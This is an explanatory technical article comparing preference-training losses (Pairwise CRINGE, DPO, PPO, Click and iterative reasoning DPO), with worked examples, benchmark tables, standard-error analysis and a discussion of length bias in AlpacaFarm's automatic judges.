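−log σ(β log(p(winner) / p_ref(winner)) − β log(p(loser) / p_ref(loser)))

If M_ref is the reference model's margin on the pair, this is simply −log σ(β(M − M_ref)).

### A fixed bias in place of a reference model

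The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β σ(β(M_ref − M)) ∇M

The sigmoid here is almost the same as the gate in Pairwise CRINGE, with M_ref in place of b and 1/β in place of τ. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, which is equivalent to the τ = 10 used in the first round of Pairwise CRINGE. With these settings, both methods reduce a pair's weight equally gradually, but the reduction is centered on M_ref here and on b in Pairwise CRINGE.

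DPO measures how far the margin has moved since training began. At the start M equals M_ref, so the sigmoid is 0.5 for every pair. Pairwise CRINGE compares every pair's margin with the same b. With b = −10 and τ = 10, a pair that starts with a margin of −50 has a gate of 0.98, while a pair that starts at +30 has a gate of 0.02, so the second pair contributes almost nothing to the loss from the beginning.

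The methods also treat badly ranked pairs differently. As the margin falls, DPO's weight on ∇M rises towards its maximum, β, whereas in Pairwise CRINGE the weight of the second path shrinks towards zero and the binary loss approaches full strength.

DPO has no separate KL term, but its reference model imposes the constraint implicitly, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Pairwise CRINGE has neither a reference model nor a KL penalty, which makes it simpler to run because there are no reference probabilities to compute. The researchers saw no sign of degradation without the penalty, though they accept that it might help in other settings. On AlpacaFarm, imitating the winning responses probably keeps the trained model fairly close to the SFT model, which generated them.

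The pairwise version also differs from DPO in applying cross-entropy to the winner, which addresses a known weakness of margin losses. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that a model can improve its margin while the winner becomes less likely, if the loser's probability falls further. For example, if the winner's log probability falls from −120 to −130 and the loser's from −100 to −140, the margin rises from −20 to 10, and the DPO loss with β = 0.1 and M_ref = −20 drops from 0.69 to 0.05.

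The cross-entropy term works against this, but the gate also weakens that term. In the same example, with b = −10, τ = 10 and the small CRINGE term left out, the pairwise loss falls from 88 to 15 even though the winner becomes less likely. Afanasyev and Iov avoid this weakening by giving the winner's likelihood a constant weight outside their own sigmoid gate. They also add a penalty that stops the loser's tokens from becoming extremely improbable, because rejected responses often contain sound grammar and partly correct reasoning. The CRINGE term has no such limit and keeps pushing those tokens down, though more and more weakly.

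### Summed or averaged log probabilities

The margin formula in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* uses the log probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The code in the paper's appendix divides that sum by the number of tokens, a large enough difference to change what the loss does.

The numbers in this example are made up, not taken from the paper. Both responses have 100 tokens. The winner's log probability is −120 and the loser's is −100, so the margin is −20 summed over tokens, or −0.2 averaged per token. The CRINGE loss averages 0.7 per losing token. The third row shows (1 − g)B / τ, which is the push on each winning token from the second gradient path divided by the push from cross-entropy.

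| | First round, summed | First round, averaged | Second round, summed | Second round, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | b = −10, τ = 10 | b = −10, τ = 10 | b = −10, τ = 1 | b = −10, τ = 1 |
| Gate g | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 1 | 0.00006 |
| Margin push relative to cross-entropy | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 1.2 |

In the first round, the summed version is mainly a margin loss, while the averaged version is mainly supervised fine-tuning on the winner. With averaging, the gate would also vary little between pairs, since average margins between −0.5 and 0.5 give gates between 0.26 and 0.28.

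In the second round, averaging would bring the gate close to zero for every pair, but the model might still learn. The researchers used AdamW, an optimizer that scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a weight that is tiny for every pair shrinks the updates much less than its size suggests.

It is unclear from the paper which version the researchers ran. The printed code cannot be exactly what they used, because it defines a function under one name and calls it under another. It also passes a single set of logits for both responses, although the model's predictions for each response depend on that response's earlier tokens. The code may be a simplified sketch, and the averaging may be part of the simplification or part of the real method.

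The hard-margin settings are better evidence. In the first round, the hard-margin version trained only on pairs with a margin of −10 or lower. For an average margin to be that low, the winner's tokens would need an average log probability of −10 or lower, which corresponds to a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000 per token. The SFT model had written both responses, so practically no pair would qualify and the model would learn nothing. Yet the hard-margin model's win rate was well above the SFT model's. Unless b is misprinted, the hard-margin experiment must have used sums, and the soft version probably did too.

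Sums also have a drawback, because they depend on length. Suppose every token has a log probability of −1, the winner has 150 tokens and the loser has 100. The summed margin is −50 and the gate, with τ = 10, is 0.98. If the shorter response wins instead, the margin is 50 and the gate is 0.002. Training would then concentrate on pairs where the longer response won, and might teach the model to write longer answers. DPO also uses sums, but subtracting M_ref removes this effect at the start of training. SimPO, a later method that Afanasyev and Iov discuss, has no reference model and averages the log probabilities instead.

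### How much the CRINGE term contributes

The values of α are far smaller here than in the 2022 experiments, so contrasting a losing token with a sampled alternative contributes very little to the training signal.

The negative token in the earlier worked example had a probability of 0.6 and received an average CRINGE push of 0.81. If that token occurs in the loser of the made-up pair above, the margin path pushes it down harder than the CRINGE term does in the first round, by a factor of about 160 with summed margins and about four with averaged margins. In the second round with summed margins, the CRINGE term pushes harder than the margin path, but its push is less than 1% as strong as the weight on the winner's cross-entropy.

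These ratios vary from pair to pair. If the winner's log probability is −110 and the loser's is −100, the summed margin is −10, where the gate is steepest. With τ = 1, the margin path then pushes the winner's tokens about 55 times as hard as cross-entropy does.

Imitating the winners probably isn't enough to improve a model on this data. When Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on the winners alone, its win rate went from 36.7% to 36.6% with simulated preferences and judges, and from 44.3% to 37.9% with human preferences and judges. Since the CRINGE term is so small, any advantage that Pairwise CRINGE has over binary CRINGE most likely comes from the margin path.

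The CRINGE term may still help, because Binary CRINGE, which has no margin path and an equally small α, scored well above fine-tuning on the winners alone. However, different teams trained the two models, so other training settings may explain the difference. Running Pairwise CRINGE with α set to zero would test this directly, but the researchers do not report such a run.

### Making new pairs from the model's own responses

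The first round of Pairwise CRINGE uses only the original preferences, so it doesn't need a reward model. The second round uses a reward model to score the language model's new responses. The whole procedure is called Pairwise Cringe Optimization.

1. Starting from the SFT model, train with the pairwise loss on the original pairs. AlpacaFarm supplies 10,000 prompts with human preferences.
2. Have the trained model write four responses to each of another 20,000 prompts.
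3. Score every response with a reward model. Keep the best and worst of the four as winner and loser, and discard the other two.
4. Add the new pairs to the original ones. Go back to the SFT model and train it with the pairwise loss on the combined data.

Steps 2 to 4 could be repeated, but the researchers stopped here and count the result as two rounds. The second round restarts from the SFT model and takes only responses from the first-round model. Any damage to the first-round model's weights is therefore not carried over directly, but flaws in its responses can still affect the second round if the reward model scores them highly.

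Keeping the best and worst of four responses produces clearer preferences than comparing two. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and worst of four would be 2.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for two. A small scoring error is less likely to reverse a pair with a larger gap. But the reward model may greatly overrate the top response. Dubois and colleagues found that optimising harder against a reward model improved win rates up to a point and then reduced them.

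The pairwise procedure also avoids the likely shortage of new bad examples in the second round of binary training. It pairs the best and worst of four responses to each prompt, so every prompt has a loser, however good the model has become. But if all four responses are good, the loss still treats every token in the loser as a mistake.

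## Pairwise CRINGE against DPO and PPO

*Some things are more CRINGE than others* compares Pairwise CRINGE with DPO in two experiments from 2023. The first trains a model to avoid repeating itself, a fault that a program can count exactly. The second trains a model to follow general instructions and adds PPO to the comparison.

### Repeated phrases

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on web text to write the sentence that follows a given passage. This SFT model then wrote two continuations of each passage, one with greedy decoding, which tends to produce loops, and one with beam search that blocked any three-word sequence that had already occurred. If the greedy continuation repeated a three-word sequence from itself or the passage, the two continuations became a training pair, with the beam search continuation as the winner. This produced 49,285 pairs without human labels.

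For the test, every model used greedy decoding without the blocking rule. The researchers counted repeated three-word sequences in each response and measured its F1 against the human continuation.

| Text | Repeats per response | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.21 | 0.1165 |
| Binary CRINGE, one round | 1.18 | 0.1125 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, one round | 1.39 | 0.1236 |
| Human text | 0.892 | – |

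Binary CRINGE and Pairwise CRINGE each removed more than 90% of the repeats in one round. Binary CRINGE removed slightly more, but its F1 fell below the SFT model's, while Pairwise CRINGE's F1 rose. A second round raised F1 for both, but Binary CRINGE's F1 still did not exceed the SFT model's.

In the final comparison, models trained with DPO and two-round Pairwise CRINGE repeated themselves about as rarely as people do, and Binary CRINGE did slightly worse. Pairwise CRINGE had a slightly higher F1 than DPO. The researchers describe the two methods' performance as similar, and they mention no second round for DPO on this task.

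Less repetition should raise F1 by itself. Suppose a ten-word response shares two words with a ten-word human sentence, which gives an F1 of 0.2. If the model writes the same ten words three times, only two of its 30 words count as matches and F1 drops to 0.1. Binary CRINGE got rid of the repetition but still lowered F1, so it probably made the text worse in some other way.

A more likely explanation than inaccurate labels is that Binary CRINGE penalises every token in the losing response, including the sound ones before the loop begins, and keeps doing so after the model has learned to prefer the winning response. The gate in Pairwise CRINGE reduces the penalty at that point. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation. Inaccurate labels can't be the reason, because every losing response here does contain the fault.

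The task is useful mainly as a controlled test, since applying the blocking rule during generation would stop GPT-2 from looping without further training.

### How AlpacaFarm works

The second experiment used AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and colleagues built to make research on preference training cheaper. All the trained models start from LLaMA 7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The benchmark supplies four sets of instructions for training and tuning:

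- 10,000 with model answers to imitate, for supervised fine-tuning
- 10,000 with two responses each, both written by the SFT model, and a crowdworker's choice between them
- 20,000 with no responses
- 2,000 for validation

The test consists of 805 further instructions from five public collections, such as giving the causes of the Great Depression or helping with handwriting. The model being tested answers each one, and a language model judges whether its answer is better than the one from Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so 50% means that the judge picks each model's answers equally often.

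The judge is a pool of 13 combinations of model and prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci-003 itself. Dubois and colleagues wanted judgments within the pool to vary about as much as people's do. The pool's judgments matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost exactly as often as a single crowdworker's did. The judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the researchers randomised the order.

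To validate the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems with automatic judges and again with human ones. The models they trained themselves learned from simulated preferences for the automatic ranking and from human preferences for the human ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. This is reassuring for large differences, but these systems were easy to rank because they were so far apart, with automatic win rates ranging from 11.3% for the original LLaMA 7B to 79.0% for GPT-4.

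When systems scored close together, the automatic judges and people sometimes ranked them differently. The automatic judges preferred a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples to the standard SFT model, by 39.2% to 36.7%, while people preferred the standard model, by 44.3% to 40.7%. A lead of two or three points with the automatic judges may therefore not reflect human preferences.

### The headline comparison

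These are the main results in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, for models trained on the human preferences.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 36.7% |
| Binary CRINGE | 47.7% |
| PPO | 48.5% |
| DPO | 50.2% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 54.7% |

The SFT figure comes from Dubois and colleagues, and the CRINGE researchers measured the others. From these results, they concluded that Pairwise CRINGE outperforms both PPO and DPO, which they called state of the art. All of these models were weak compared with the best systems of the time. GPT-4, prompted to keep its answers short, scored 79.0% on the same test.

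The 4.5-point lead over DPO comes from an unequal comparison, in which Pairwise CRINGE had two rounds of training and DPO had one. In the second round, the CRINGE model also learned from its own responses to the 20,000 extra instructions, ranked by a reward model. That reward model had learned from human preferences in AlpacaFarm, so the second round needed no new human labels. But it gave Pairwise CRINGE up to 20,000 training pairs that DPO did not have, on top of the original 10,000.

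Later in the paper, the researchers reported a fairer comparison, in which they gave DPO a second round in the same way, but with the DPO loss in place of the pairwise one. They called this iterative DPO and noted that the original DPO paper does not prescribe it. The next table compares methods after the same number of rounds.

| Loss | One round | Two rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% | 1.8 |
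| Hard-margin CRINGE | 47.8% | 49.9% | 2.1 |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% | 3.4 |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% | 2.7 |

Pairwise CRINGE still leads DPO, but only by 1.8 points after one round of training and 1.1 after two. Giving DPO a second round as well removes about three quarters of the headline lead. DPO also gained more from that round than any version of CRINGE did, so the benefit of repeated training does not depend on the CRINGE loss.

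The paper's emphasis shifted toward iterative training. The first version, from December 2023, was subtitled "Preference Optimization with the Pairwise Cringe Loss", and its abstract did not mention iterative DPO. By April 2024, the subtitle began with "Iterative Preference Optimization".

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes both CRINGE losses alongside iterative DPO, which it classes as on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just written. The AlpacaFarm procedure fits this description only loosely. The SFT model wrote the responses in the original human preference pairs, so the first round starts with data from the model being trained. The second round restarts from the SFT model and trains it on a better model's responses as well as its own.

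### The PPO model

The CRINGE researchers tested a PPO model that Dubois and colleagues had already trained on human preferences. That training had used the reward model and the 20,000 extra instructions, so the appropriate comparison is with two-round Pairwise CRINGE, which scored 6.2 points higher. Even after one round, without either resource, Pairwise CRINGE beat PPO by 3.5 points and DPO beat it by 1.7.

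A lead of 6.2 points is substantial, but it is over one particular PPO model, and PPO's results depend heavily on implementation details. Dubois and colleagues found, for example, that training became unstable if they normalised the advantages (estimates of how much better a choice turned out than expected) separately within each small batch. PPO also trains a second network to predict the reward a response will get, and they found that initialising it from the reward model worked much better than initialising it from the SFT model. Their best results came after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. More tuning might have given PPO a higher win rate, though the same is true of Pairwise CRINGE.

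Crowdworkers preferred the PPO model trained on human preferences to Davinci-003 in 55.1% of comparisons. This can't be compared with the 54.7% for Pairwise CRINGE, which came from automatic judges, and the CRINGE models have no human win rate. Dubois and colleagues put the cost of a human evaluation at $242 per model, so human evaluations of the final CRINGE and DPO models would have cost about $500.

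### Simulated preferences

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences. Here the same pool of 13 judges chose the winners for the training data, and a program reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators.

| Method | Trained by | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 responses | Dubois and colleagues | 45.0% |
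| Binary CRINGE, one round | CRINGE researchers | 45.6% |
| PPO | Dubois and colleagues | 46.8% |
| DPO, one round | Dubois and colleagues | 46.8% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, one round | CRINGE researchers | 50.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE, two rounds | CRINGE researchers | 54.5% |

The language model in the first row has no preference training. The SFT model generates 1,024 responses to each instruction, and a reward model picks one.

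With simulated preferences, Pairwise CRINGE leads DPO by 3.8 points after one round, about twice its lead with human preferences. The CRINGE researchers trained DPO themselves for the human-preference comparison, where it reached 50.2%, but they took the simulated-preference score from another team's earlier paper. It is therefore unclear how much of the larger gap comes from the loss rather than differences in training. They did not report iterative DPO with simulated preferences, so there is no other two-round result to compare with Pairwise CRINGE's 54.5%.

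The same judges labelled the training data and scored the results in this experiment, as in several earlier CRINGE tests. This could have inflated the win rates, because the model might have learned the judges' peculiarities. There is little sign of that here, since Pairwise CRINGE did no better with simulated preferences than with human ones after one round (50.6% against 52.0%) or two (54.5% against 54.7%). But the random reversals may have cancelled some of the advantage of being scored by the same judges.

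### How much could be chance

A win rate close to 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) = 0.0176

Dubois and colleagues report standard errors of about this size for their own results. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the errors are independent.

The CRINGE researchers averaged each result over three random seeds, which should reduce the error, but they did not publish the spread between seeds. If the three results were completely independent, the standard error of a difference would fall to about 1.4 points. They aren't independent, because all three use the same 805 instructions. However, all the methods were also tested on those instructions, so some of the luck in choosing them cancels out when one win rate is subtracted from another. The table gives a rough range based on 1.4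 and 2.5 points.

| Lead of Pairwise CRINGE over | Rounds | Lead in points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| DPO | 2 | 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Hard-margin CRINGE | 1 | 4.2 | 1.7 to 2.9 |
| Hard-margin CRINGE | 2 | 4.8 | 1.9 to 3.3 |
| Binary CRINGE | 1 | 6.1 | 2.4 to 4.2 |
| Binary CRINGE | 2 | 7.0 | 2.8 to 4.9 |

A difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. By this measure, Pairwise CRINGE is clearly better than Binary CRINGE and probably better than the hard-margin version, but it has not been shown to be better than DPO.

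It is also unclear what the seeds varied. The PPO result carries the same "average of 3 seeds" mark, but there was only one trained PPO model, so its seeds can have affected only the sampling of responses or the judging. If this was also true of the other rows, the averages leave out the variation between training runs, and the real uncertainty is larger than it appears in the table.

Tuning also makes the comparison with DPO less certain. The researchers adjusted three settings for Pairwise CRINGE (α, b and τ) and used different values in each round. With b = 0 instead of −10, its win rate after the first round was 50.9% and its lead over DPO shrank to 0.7 points. DPO has one comparable setting, β. The appendix to the first version lists the settings for the CRINGE models trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences but gives no β for DPO, so readers can't tell how thoroughly the researchers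 tuned DPO.

Pairwise CRINGE was ahead of DPO in both rounds, and its advantage is most likely a point or two. But both results come from the same test set, instructions and judges, so they are weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be.

### What the soft margin contributes

Hard-margin CRINGE helps show where Pairwise CRINGE's advantage over Binary CRINGE comes from. Hard-margin CRINGE selects pairs by their margin, but only Pairwise CRINGE's soft gate also increases the margin directly.

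| Change | Gain, one round | Gain, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| From Binary to hard-margin CRINGE | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| From hard-margin to Pairwise CRINGE | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Total | 6.1 | 7.0 |

In both rounds, about 70% of the improvement came with the soft gate. The researchers suspect that the gradient through the gate is responsible. This is plausible, but the soft gate also gives pairs intermediate weights instead of full weight or none, and the two versions used different values of α and, in the second round, of b. A run with a soft gate but no gradient through it would separate these effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

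If the researchers are right, most of Pairwise CRINGE's gain over Binary CRINGE comes from the part of the loss that most resembles DPO. DPO's score supports this. DPO has neither the CRINGE term nor cross-entropy on the winner, and trains only on the margin relative to a reference model. Yet after one round it scored 4.3 points higher than Binary CRINGE and 2.4 higher than the hard-margin version, both of which use the CRINGE term without a margin gradient. Contrasting each losing token with a sampled alternative was therefore not necessary for a good result on this benchmark.

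The term's contribution to Pairwise CRINGE is unknown, because the researchers report no run without it. The term may have helped even though the best values of α were small.

AlpacaFarm offers some evidence on how much a second round would achieve by imitation alone, a question the earlier CRINGE experiments left open. Dubois and colleagues tested expert iteration, in which the SFT model writes many responses to each extra instruction, a reward model picks the best, and the SFT model trains on these with ordinary cross-entropy. The method uses no rejected responses. Its best version, which picked from 16 responses, raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.9% with simulated preferences and judges, and from 44.3% to 45.7% with human preferences and judges.

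These gains are much smaller than those of DPO or any version of CRINGE. The comparison is imperfect, because expert iteration started with the SFT model's responses and the second CRINGE round with those of an already improved model. Different teams also ran the experiments. Still, imitating responses that a reward model scores highly was not enough to match those methods on AlpacaFarm, whereas it accounted for nearly all of the gain in reward-model score in the first round of the BlenderBot experiments. The rejected responses seem to matter on AlpacaFarm, whether training uses them through CRINGE, DPO or both.

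### Longer answers and the automatic judge

Preference training on AlpacaFarm makes models write more. Dubois and colleagues measured the average length of the answers from models trained on human preferences.

| Model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| SFT | 278 |
| SFT model fine-tuned further on the winning responses | 371 |
| Expert iteration, best of 16 | 458 |
| PPO, after 200 steps | 496 |
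| PPO, after 80 steps | 624 |
| PPO, after 40 steps | 683 |

Longer answers also tend to win. The automatic judges preferred the longer of two answers 64% of the time, and people 62%. Length alone doesn't guarantee a win, though. The second model in the table wrote longer answers than the SFT model but had a lower human win rate, and the original LLaMA 7B hardly ever won with answers that averaged 951 characters.

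The extra text may be useful, but it may also be wrong. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model replied only that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human preferences gave a short history of the city, which is a better answer in most respects, but it wrongly said that Otto von Bismarck was the mayor. The PPO model trained on simulated preferences invented a Roman conquest and the name "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues doubted whether the training had improved the models' knowledge or accuracy.

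They did not correct for length at first, because people shared the automatic judges' preference for longer answers. They changed their minds after the test became a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval, where developers could raise their scores by making models more verbose. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect, with GPT-4 Turbo now both the judge and the opponent. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

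Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. For each model, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = σ(a + c × tanh(d / s) + e × h)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, d is the difference in length between the model's answer and the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The number h represents the difficulty of the instruction, and the regression estimates a, c and e for each model. The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero.

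As a made-up example, suppose that a = −0.2 and c = 0.6, that the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, and that difficulty has no effect. The predicted win rate is σ(−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76), or 56%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model would lose more often than it wins if the answers were equally long.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same prompts. The correlation between the leaderboard's model rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models in common, the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

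The correction changed some scores enough to reverse the ranking of two models. One DPO-trained model, which picked the best of 16 responses and wrote 2,616 characters on average, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

These numbers don't transfer directly to the CRINGE results, which came from a different pool of judges and a different opponent. One of AlpacaFarm's 13 judges had instructions to prefer long answers, and another had instructions to prefer short ones. The CRINGE researchers limited answers to 300 tokens, as AlpacaFarm does. This prevents extremely long answers but still allows ones much longer than the SFT model's average of 278 characters, which is well under 100 tokens.

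The concern applies to Pairwise CRINGE in particular because, if its margin is a sum over tokens, it gives more weight to pairs in which the longer response won. DPO does not do this at the start of training. The model trained with Pairwise CRINGE may therefore have learned to write longer answers than the DPO model, and a small difference in length could produce a lead of one or two points. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* reports neither the length of the models' answers nor win rates corrected for it, so the size of this effect is unknown.

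## Tests by other groups and the move to repeated DPO

All the CRINGE results described so far came from researchers at Meta, where the loss was invented. Comparisons by other groups are hard to find. The main one is in *Click*, where Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) used CRINGE as one of six baselines for their own method. Their paper appeared six months before Pairwise CRINGE, so it covers only the binary loss. The pairwise version seems to have had no outside test.

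### Toxic replies in the Click experiment

Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University started from a 365-million-parameter BlenderBot, about the size of the one in the 2022 safety experiment. They used data from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies, with each message labeled safe or unsafe.

Each model generated 25 replies to every test prompt, sampling each token from the most probable ones, which together held 90% of the probability. A classifier trained on the dataset's labels then checked each reply for toxicity. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply.

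Toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 replies to a prompt is toxic, is a much harsher test than the 2022 one, which used a single reply per prompt. After one round of CRINGE in 2022, the classifier rejected 5.5% of replies. A model with that rejection rate on every prompt would have a toxicity probability of 1 − 0.945^25, or 0.76.

A larger BlenderBot scored the replies to produce the output perplexity in the table, where lower values mean more predictable text. The last column gives the number of distinct two-word sequences in the 25 replies, divided by the length of the replies, so a low value means the replies resemble one another.

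| Method | Toxicity probability, test | Toxicity probability, validation | Output perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic replies only | 0.450 | 0.507 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 0.510 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 0.512 | 9.06 | 0.42 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 0.353 | 8.92 | 0.40 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 0.208 | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.164 | 0.206 | 7.93 | 0.26 |
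| Click | 0.084 | 0.110 | 6.48 | 0.49 |

GeDi and DExperts are guided decoding methods that use two extra language models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, to adjust the main model's next-token probabilities.

CRINGE did no better here than fine-tuning on good replies alone. Its lead of 1.3 points on the test prompts is smaller than the standard error of either score (about 1.4 points with 1,299 prompts), and it scored slightly lower on the validation prompts. It also had the highest output perplexity of any method. Unlikelihood did no better than fine-tuning either, so the results did not reproduce the large gap between CRINGE and unlikelihood that Adolphs and colleagues found on toxic prompts.

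One likely reason is the weight α on the CRINGE term. Zheng and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while the original safety experiment had used values from 0.5 to 5. A larger α might have reduced toxicity further, but they chose 0.2, so 0.3 apparently looked no better on the validation data.

The mix of good and bad replies may also have mattered. The paper lists 26,396 toxic and 8,241 non-toxic replies in the training data. These two labels could be the wrong way round, because BlenderBot itself gave only about five toxic replies in 20 to the training prompts. Suppose a harmless token occurs in r bad replies for every good one. The earlier balance between cross-entropy and CRINGE then becomes

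p = 1 / (1 + αr)

With α = 0.2, the token's probability would settle at 0.61 if the counts are right (r = 3.2) and at 0.94 if they are reversed (r = 0.31). In the first case, CRINGE would have disturbed a lot of ordinary wording, which would fit the high perplexity.

CRINGE probably also had only one round of training. The paper reports a second round only for Click, and that round lowered Click's toxicity probability from 0.084 to 0.056 but raised its perplexity from 6.48 to 7.71. Even in its first round, Click had the advantage of training on BlenderBot's own replies, labelled by the classifier that later scored the test. CRINGE's second round is meant to supply this kind of data. The comparison therefore favours Click, but the comparison with DIRECTOR is fairer because DIRECTOR also learned from the dataset's labels. CRINGE and DIRECTOR had scored within a point of each other in 2022,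 but DIRECTOR was far ahead in this test.

Part of DIRECTOR's lead came from changing the subject. In the printed examples, it offered to talk about Mountain Dew instead, using a stock phrase that also occurs in the dataset's conversations. GeDi used the same phrase, which helps explain why both models' replies were so repetitive. The CRINGE model answered more freely, but sometimes badly. When asked whether it liked people of all races, for example, it said that it loved people of all colors and was a big fan of police brutality.

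Crowdworkers compared Click's replies with each baseline's on 100 prompts and rated Click's as less toxic. They saw little difference in fluency between Click and CRINGE, preferring Click in 24% of comparisons and CRINGE in 19%, with the rest tied. CRINGE's replies may therefore have looked less odd to people than their high perplexity suggests.

### Choosing the alternative to a bad reply

Click differs from CRINGE mainly in where the good alternative comes from. CRINGE samples a single token that nobody has checked. Click has the model write 20 replies to each training prompt, lets the classifier sort them, and pairs each toxic reply with a non-toxic one. It then adds a margin loss to cross-entropy on good replies:

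max(0, γ − M)

Here the margin M is the log probability of the non-toxic reply minus that of the toxic one. This experiment uses γ = 20, so training raises each pair's margin until it reaches 20, then stops updating on that pair. This is close to the margin path in Pairwise CRINGE, but with a sharp cut-off instead of the gradual gate.

Click pairs a toxic reply with the non-toxic reply whose probability under the model is closest below its own. When Zheng and colleagues picked the non-toxic reply at random instead, the toxicity probability rose from 0.084 to 0.105. When they picked the least probable one, it rose to 0.200. They argue that two replies of very different probability also differ in fluency and coherence, so the model learns about those qualities instead of toxicity. They also argue that promoting an improbable reply harms the model's writing.

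CRINGE's top-k rule applies the same reasoning to individual tokens by sampling only from the model's k most likely tokens. Click's results support this part of the design. They also suggest that checking the alternative helps, though the experiment changed too many things at once to show how much.

### Repeated rounds without CRINGE

Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jason Weston, who worked on both CRINGE papers, later worked on several methods that kept the repeated rounds but used DPO as the loss. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) removed the separate reward model. In each round the language model answers a new set of prompts, scores its own answers, and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. But language models are poor at judging whether a chain of reasoning is correct. In a follow-up that year, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues reported that the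 method worked well for general instructions but brought only modest gains on reasoning tasks.

Pang and colleagues therefore chose problems with known answers that a program can check, including those in GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems.

1. The model writes 30 solutions, with reasoning, to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one. Solutions that reach it are possible winners and the others possible losers. A human-written solution joins the winners, in case the model never got the problem right.
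3. The program forms ten pairs per problem, which leaves 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering.
4. The model trains on these pairs, and the result writes the solutions for the next round.

The researchers trained with the DPO loss and an extra term:

DPO loss − α × log p(winner) / length of winner

The extra term is cross-entropy on the winning solution, averaged over its tokens, and α was 1. The DPO part uses the previous round's model as its reference model. Unlike the second round of Pairwise CRINGE, each round continues from the latest model instead of going back to the starting model, and uses only the newest pairs.

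The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model, on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Cross-entropy on winners only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO only | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO and cross-entropy, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
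| Two rounds | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% | – | – |

Pang and colleagues call the cross-entropy term crucial. The GSM8K results support this, because the combined loss beat DPO by 11.3 points and cross-entropy by 7.9. On the other tests, one term alone scored almost as well as the combination, with DPO within 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge and cross-entropy within 0.9 points on MATH. These differences are only a little over one standard error.

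The researchers also tracked the log probabilities of the solutions during training on GSM8K. With DPO alone, the winners became less likely, even though their margin over the losers kept growing. With cross-entropy alone, the losers became more likely along with the winners, presumably because right and wrong solutions to a problem share most of their text. Only training with both losses made the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

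DPO starting from a model already fine-tuned on the winning responses reached 60.3% on GSM8K, slightly less than DPO without the extra stage. The cross-entropy loss apparently has to be part of preference training, not just applied before it.

### The two cross-entropy terms

Binary CRINGE, from 2022, combined cross-entropy on good responses with a penalty on bad ones, and Pairwise CRINGE kept that combination. The GSM8K results support the combination but not the contrast with a sampled token, which the experiment did not use.

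The gate in Pairwise CRINGE weakens the cross-entropy term as the margin grows during training, whereas Pang and colleagues keep the weight of theirs fixed.

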